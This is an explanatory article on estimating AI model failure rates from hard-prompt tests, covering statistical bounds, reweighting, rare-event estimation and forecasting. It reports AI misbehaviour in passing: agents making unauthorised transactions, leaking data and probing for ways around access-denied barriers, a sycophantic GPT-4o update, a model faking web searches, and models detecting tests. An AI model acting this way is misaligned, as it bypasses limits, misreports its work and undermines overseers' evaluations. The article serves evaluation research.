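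OpenAI's tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces show that the most common kind of failure can change without any new training. Unauthorised transactions were the most common of seven kinds of failure for all four models tested, with rates from 6.8% for Astra to 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate dropped to 7.4%, and for every model some other failure, such as leaking data, became the most common. Users get this policy by default, so a tester who had picked the hardest tasks without it would have picked the wrong ones for them.

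People's sense of difficulty is not a safe guide either. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature that the language models of the time still made mistakes on tasks people find easy, even as newer versions improved on harder ones. Models have improved a lot since then, but they can still fail in situations that don't look difficult. In one test that OpenAI calls very simple, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and the model only has to say so in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do this ten times as often as Astra. In another test, an agent should respect a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, although most of the situations were low-stakes.

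### Why an old model's failures may be easy for a new one

The simplest reason is chance. A language model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts once each. On 500 of them it has a 40% chance of failing, and on the other 9,500 it has a 1% chance. It will fail about 200 of the first group and 95 of the second, and the developer keeps these 295 prompts as a hard set. If the unchanged model answers them again, it will fail about 81, and its score on the set will rise from 0% to about 73%.

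A fair comparison therefore requires running the old model again. OpenAI ran the August version of GPT-5 on its mental health and emotional reliance sets after creating those sets, so chance probably explains little of the jump from 27% to 92%.

Another reason is that developers try to correct known failures through training, which makes the prompts that exposed them easier. Software testers have the same problem when they rerun tests after programmers have fixed the faults those tests found. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower than Astra on its fixed set of attacks, because the attacker models had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's higher score is good evidence that it resists those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist attacks designed to defeat it.

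The figures for non-violent wrongdoing suggest that the failure rate on hard prompts can fall much more sharply than the rate in traffic. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate on hard prompts fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, while the rate in traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. Anyone who saw only the hard-prompt score might have thought the problem was solved, although a set of a few hundred prompts could record no failures by luck.

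The extremism set was even less informative. All four models had a failure rate of zero on it, while the rate in traffic rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The prompts that had been difficult for earlier models were no longer difficult for these four, and the set did not include whatever was causing the failures in traffic.

Old failures are still worth testing because they can return. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which might find new weaknesses.

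### What ordinary use has exposed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. The tests before release had looked good, but none of them specifically measured flattery. A user could expose the problem with a simple prompt, such as one that described a bad business idea and asked for an opinion.

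A team can't collect hard prompts for a failure it hasn't thought of. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and say that an automated review of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but OpenAI wasn't tracking this kind of failure at the time. With GPT-5.4, it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, more than twice as often as unsafe content about violence.

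OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The post acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. The same message can therefore be harder late in a conversation than at the start, so a tester can't rank messages by difficulty without knowing what came before them.

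OpenAI responded by building a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. By October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on longer conversations. How worrying the remaining failures are depends on whether such a figure counts messages or whole conversations. In the later Astra tests with simulated users, the figure is the share of individual messages that comply with policy. If 99% of messages complied and failures were independent, a conversation with 100 replies would contain at least one violation 63% of the time.

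Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and alignment, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a difficult test prompt could cause fewer failures than an easier message from a user. Hard sets made up of real conversations should have less of this problem because they look more like ordinary use.

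### Are harmful answers concentrated in a few kinds of request?

A developer may not need to know the single hardest prompt. Many harmful answers can occur only if the conversation turns to a particular subject, and developers know which subjects. A request for a recipe, for example, is unlikely to produce advice about self-harm. If nearly all the serious failures come from a few recognisable kinds of request, a hard set that covers those kinds well could include most of the prompts that cause them.

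The traffic data partly support this view. Across the nine categories in the earlier table, GPT-5.4 produced about 274 unsafe results per 100,000 responses, and 63% of them were sexual content or harassment (a response may count in more than one category). Failures in the workplace tests were similarly concentrated. Without the written policy, most of the models made unauthorised transactions, leaked data and sent unauthorised messages much more often than they took destructive actions or disrupted services.

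Models also fail far more often on hard prompts than on ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 failed on at least 1% of the prompts in seven of the nine hard sets, while failures in traffic stayed below 0.2% of responses in every category. For those seven, at least the weak form of the worst-case assumption looks reasonable, namely that the model fails more often on the hard set than on average traffic.

However, sensitive conversations are hard to recognise. OpenAI says that in its most ambiguous tests, the user's harmful intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. When a subject is rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other messages, then in a million messages it would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Requiring stronger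 evidence before flagging a message would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the real cases.

The list of sensitive subjects also has to grow as developers discover new problems. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. Williams and colleagues report emotional reliance failures in 32.1 of every 100,000 responses with GPT-5.4, up from 12.6 with GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 rate is more than eight times the rate for self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for longer.

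Even if sensitive messages are much more likely to cause failures, most failures can come from ordinary messages. Suppose 0.1% of messages are about a recognised sensitive subject, and the model fails on 5% of those but on only one in 10,000 of the rest. In a million messages, there would be 50 failures on sensitive subjects and about 100 on everything else. A sensitive message would be 500 times as likely to cause a failure, but a hard set made up only of such messages would miss two thirds of the failures that users see.

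## What failure rate can a hard-prompt test support?

If a model passes all 3,000 prompts in a hard set, the zero-failure rule gives a ceiling of 0.10% on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Depending on how the tester chose the prompts, that ceiling could apply to those 3,000 prompts, to a larger population of hard prompts, or to everything users send.

### Three claims after a test with no failures

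The narrowest claim is about the fixed prompts themselves. The tester has to make even this claim statistically, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If prompt i fails with probability p_i, all n prompts pass with probability

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The probability that all n prompts pass is never larger than (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average of the prompts' individual failure probabilities p_i. The ceiling therefore applies to p̄. If someone sent the same 3,000 prompts to the same model again, the expected share of failures would be at most 0.10%. Passes on 59 hand-picked prompts put a ceiling of 4.95% on the average failure rate of those 59 prompts, but not on that of any others. These ceilings hold only if the tester keeps the model and its settings unchanged, collects each answer independently and notices every failure.

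The average failure rate can be low even when some prompts fail fairly often, and running each prompt once tells us very little about any single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

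A claim about a population of hard prompts requires a rule for which prompts belong to it and a random sample of those prompts. If a company has 40,000 conversations that users reported last year and draws 3,000 of them at random, the 0.10% ceiling applies to all 40,000 but not to next year's reports. A collection of prompts that red-teamers saved is not a random sample of any population, so it supports only a claim about those prompts.

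To make a claim about the failure rate in use, the tester also has to relate the hard prompts to ordinary ones. One way is to make the worst-case assumption that ordinary prompts fail no more often than the hard ones. The 0.10% ceiling then applies to both, but the evidence that testers can rank prompts by difficulty is mixed. The other way is to find out how the mix of prompts in the test differs from the mix in use.

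Developers often publish results at or near zero without stating any of these claims. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". They cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. Under the zero-failure rule, its true misgrading rate in that test could still be as high as 0.11%.

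### When the test mix differs from use

Suppose the tester can sort prompts into kinds. Kind i makes up a share w_i of use and t_i of the test, and fails at rate p_i in both. If no kind is more than M times as common in use as in the test, then w_i ≤ M·t_i for every kind, and

Σ w_i·p_i ≤ M × Σ t_i·p_i

The sum on the right is the failure rate in the test, so the failure rate in use is at most M times the test rate. With 3,000 randomly drawn prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the test rate is 0.10%. If M = 20, the upper bound on the rate in use is 20 × 0.10%, or about 2%.

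A hard set could easily have M = 20. Suppose ordinary prompts make up 99.9% of use but only 5% of the test, so they are about 20 times as common in use as in the test. About 150 of the test's 3,000 prompts are then ordinary, and passing those 150 alone would also give a ceiling of about 2%. The other 2,850 prompts, all hard, barely lower the ceiling.

The bound also holds if the test prompts of each kind fail more often than users' prompts of that kind. It can be wrong if the test prompts fail less often, for example because the tester wrote short, tidy medical questions and users send long, confused ones.

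If the test omits a kind of prompt, no value of M is large enough. The tester has to assume that this kind might always fail, which adds its whole share of use to the ceiling. If the missing kinds make up 3% of use, the ceiling rises from 2% to 5%, and further testing of the other kinds can't bring it below 3%. The tester also has to know that share, and nobody can know it for a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

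Engineers who test the systems that shut down nuclear reactors have the same problem, because different kinds of event, or classes of demand, can trigger a shutdown. The international safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that the tests have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what happens when the two distributions differ. If all the tests pass, and class i had n_i of them, their ceiling is

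the largest value of w_i / n_i, multiplied by ln(1 / (1 − C))

where C is the confidence. At 95% confidence the logarithm is about 3. Since n_i is the total number of tests multiplied by t_i, this is the M-times bound again.

The derivation finds the failure rates that would cause the most failures in operation while still leaving a reasonable chance that every test passes. Those failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. The simple formula assumes at least three tests in that class at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. If a class had no tests, failures there could not have affected the result, so the same reasoning assigns it a failure rate of 100%.

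In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes. The third class has six tests because engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. The table shows the 95% ceiling on the failure rate if the engineers' estimates are wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

| Tests | Demands in operation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | As expected | 0.10% |
| Original 3,000 | Third class makes up 10.2% | 4.0% |
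| 300 more in the third class | Any one class 10 points more common | 0.22% |
| 300 more in every class | Any one class 10 points more common | 0.10% |

The second row is 40 times worse than the first, with the same system and test results. The simple formula gives 5.1% here because it is conservative. Adding 300 tests to the third class fixes most of the problem, but then the first class, with 234 tests, becomes the weak point. A formula another researcher proposed in 2013 gives only 0.21% for the second row, so a reasonable-looking correction can be far too optimistic.

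An AI developer could use the same remedy and add prompts of any kind that might become more common. Each prompt would have to be drawn separately from that kind, because 300 rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test than to 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds on software reliability that allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent.

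Engineers can sometimes bound the failure rate of conventional software without sorting inputs into kinds. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases finds a maximum failure rate that holds however the use changes. This would be hard for a language model, which runs much the same code for every prompt.

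### Most of the uncertainty is in ordinary prompts

Suppose hard prompts make up 0.1% of use, and thorough testing shows that the model fails on 10% of them. The tester also draws 300 ordinary prompts at random, and the model passes them all.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.99% at most | 0.99% at most |

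The failure rate in use is therefore between 0.01% and 1.00%. A service that receives a billion prompts a day would have between 100,000 and 10 million failures a day. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts, even though the model never failed on one.

If the developer fixed every failure on hard prompts, the ceiling would drop only from 1.00% to 0.99%. If it instead tested ordinary prompts and found no failures, the ceiling would fall to 0.11% after 3,000 prompts and 0.02% after 30,000. The worst-case assumption doesn't help in this example, because a 10% failure rate on hard prompts gives a ceiling of 10% for ordinary ones.

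If the hard prompts in the test are a fair sample of the hard prompts that users send, the failure rate in use can't be below 0.01%, however well the model handles everything else. This lower limit can be enough to show that a model doesn't meet its requirement. A developer may also have good reason to work on these failures first, since one bad answer to a suicidal user can matter more than thousands of answers that get a date wrong.

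### Reweighting a skewed sample

A tester who knows both mixes can correct for the difference by reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling. Each failure counts as w_i / t_i instead of 1, so failures on prompts that the test over-represents count for less.

Suppose hard prompts are 1% of use and half of a 1,000-prompt test. A failure on a hard prompt gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and one on an ordinary prompt gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If the model fails on 25 hard prompts and no ordinary ones, its raw failure rate is 2.5%, but its estimated failure rate in use is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from use would probably have included no failures.

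However, a single failure on an ordinary prompt would have raised the estimate fivefold, to about 0.25%. Reweighting reduces the number of tests needed when nearly all the failures are where the tester looked for them, but it can't reveal failures in kinds of use that the test barely covers.

Researchers have used reweighting to test automated driving, where crashes are far too rare to estimate their rate from road tests. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's acceleration changed at random every four seconds, and the automated car followed a standard formula for keeping its distance. Ordinary random simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The researchers then concentrated on dangerous sequences and reweighted the results, so they could check with about 1,000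 runs whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. This would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random simulation.

Arief and colleagues also explain how reweighting can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose a system fails when some random measurement is more than four standard deviations above or below its average, which happens 6.3 times in 100,000. A tester who has thought only of high values centres the test on +4. The test almost never produces a value below −4, so the estimate settles at about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate, and looks more precise as more results are collected.

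The same thing happened in one of their experiments, where a simple reweighting method found only one of two separate failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but the error calculated for them was less than 5% in most cases.

### Using passes to rule out failures

To avoid this kind of underestimate, Arief and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the failure rate. They assume that failures are monotone, meaning that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in every situation at least as extreme in all respects. A pass in an extreme situation therefore rules out failure in every situation that is milder in all respects.

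For example, suppose harder braking by the car in front and a smaller starting gap can only make a crash more likely. In one simulation, the automated car avoids a crash when the braking is harder than 99.9% of real braking and the gap is smaller than 99.9% of real gaps. It would then avoid a crash in every situation with gentler braking and a larger gap. At most 0.2% of real situations have harder braking or a smaller gap than the simulation, so the crash rate is at most 0.2%.

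This method makes the worst-case assumption, with an allowance for everything beyond the tested extreme. More passed tests enlarge the safe region and lower the upper bound on the failure rate. The method trains a neural network to keep every unproven situation outside the safe region, then uses reweighting to estimate how often situations outside that region occur.

The method needs a reliable ordering of situations and a known distribution of how often they occur. If real drivers brake hard more often than the simulation assumes, the ceiling on the failure rate is too low. The researchers describe their driving example as only close to monotone, and they offer no guarantee for systems that aren't.

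Prompts are a much worse fit, because testers can't reliably rank them by difficulty and a model may pass a hard one by luck.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested reweighting on language models with one, two or four layers, small enough that they could measure the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs. The inputs were random text of eight kinds, such as strings of English words, and the task was to estimate how often a model would choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next one. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

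Their reweighting methods search for inputs that push the model towards the token, then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. Another method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find the unlikely ones. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

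Reweighting gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But reweighting works only if the search succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, although the output's probability is easy to calculate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same benchmark and found that the reweighting estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. A fitted adjustment had hidden this in the earlier comparison, but it relied on the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

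Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting a rare event into a chain of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event, for instance, could become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombining method did better because it erred on the high side. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates.

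These experiments were very different from a safety test of a chatbot. The random text came from an exact formula, with each token independent of the others, but nobody has a formula for what users will type. A failure in the experiments was a single token, while most harmful answers are many tokens long.

### How often does one prompt fail?

Angell and colleagues study full answers from larger models, but for one prompt at a time. They make an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activations. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes an answer once in 100 tries and the original would write it once in a million, that answer counts for 1/10,000. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.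 About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a rare failure occurs by reversing the effect of the training that made it rare. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then shift them in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to measure, and extrapolate from there to the unaltered model. In one example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its timing. Two thousand runs of the unaltered model typically contain no failures, but 1,024 runs of the altered model contained 124. Of 41 estimates in the study, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

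Reweighting requires access to the full token probabilities of both versions, so an outside tester can't do it through an ordinary chat interface. Like the driving tests, it can also miss some forms of a failure. The altered model may rarely produce those forms, and the reweighted estimate can then be badly wrong. The extrapolation did better in those cases, but it assumes that the trend in the altered models continues back to the original.

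Two other recent methods find the rare failures in different ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling only from the original model, but spending more of the budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes retraining a model to fail more often, without needing any examples of the failure to start with.

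To estimate the failure rate in use, a tester has to average over many prompts drawn from use, because even a precise rate for one prompt may not hold for a reworded version of it. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The sample can still miss a rare kind of prompt, however accurately the tester measures the failure rate for each prompt in it.

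### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad output, and then examines how this probability rises towards the riskiest end of the sample.

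Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. According to extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, −log p should often shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, the tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Riskiest prompt in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
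| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. To test this method, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

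Across those sample sizes, the predictions were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. Most of the experiments measured only the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, because calculating this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted three quarters of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

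Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across all the requests. That chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. If 500,000 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions. The researchers did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing how the tested model responds. Their forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas popular models answer billions of prompts a day.

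### When use changes or users adapt

Usage can change because a known kind of prompt becomes more common or because users start sending a new kind. The table shows how each change affects each method.

| Method | A known kind becomes more common | Users send a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| M-times bound | Recalculate M; no new tests needed | Add the new kind's whole share |
| Reweighting | Recalculate the weights; the estimate may be poor if that kind had few tests | The estimate leaves out any failures on the new kind |
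| Monotone ceiling | Recalculate how often situations fall outside the safe region | The ceiling fails if the new kind doesn't fit the ordering |
| Rates for single prompts | Average them again with the new shares | Measure the new prompts |
| Extreme-value forecast | Draw a new sample and refit the trend | Draw a new sample; the old forecast may be far too low |

A developer that keeps its results separated by kind can therefore respond to many changes without retesting. If it has published only a single average, nobody else can correct for those changes.

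Attackers are harder to deal with because they can look for a kind of prompt that fails and send only that kind, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can handle this in principle, but every kind then needs enough tests to support the claim on its own. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, each kind needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 150,000 for 50 kinds. Even then, the claim holds only if the attacker draws prompts at random from the chosen kind, and a real attacker would look for the worst prompt within it.

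An attacker can also keep trying, so a failure rate per prompt is less informative than the chance of success within a stated number of attempts, such as the 15 per scenario in Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra. A developer can measure that chance for the attacks it has, but attackers may find better ones.
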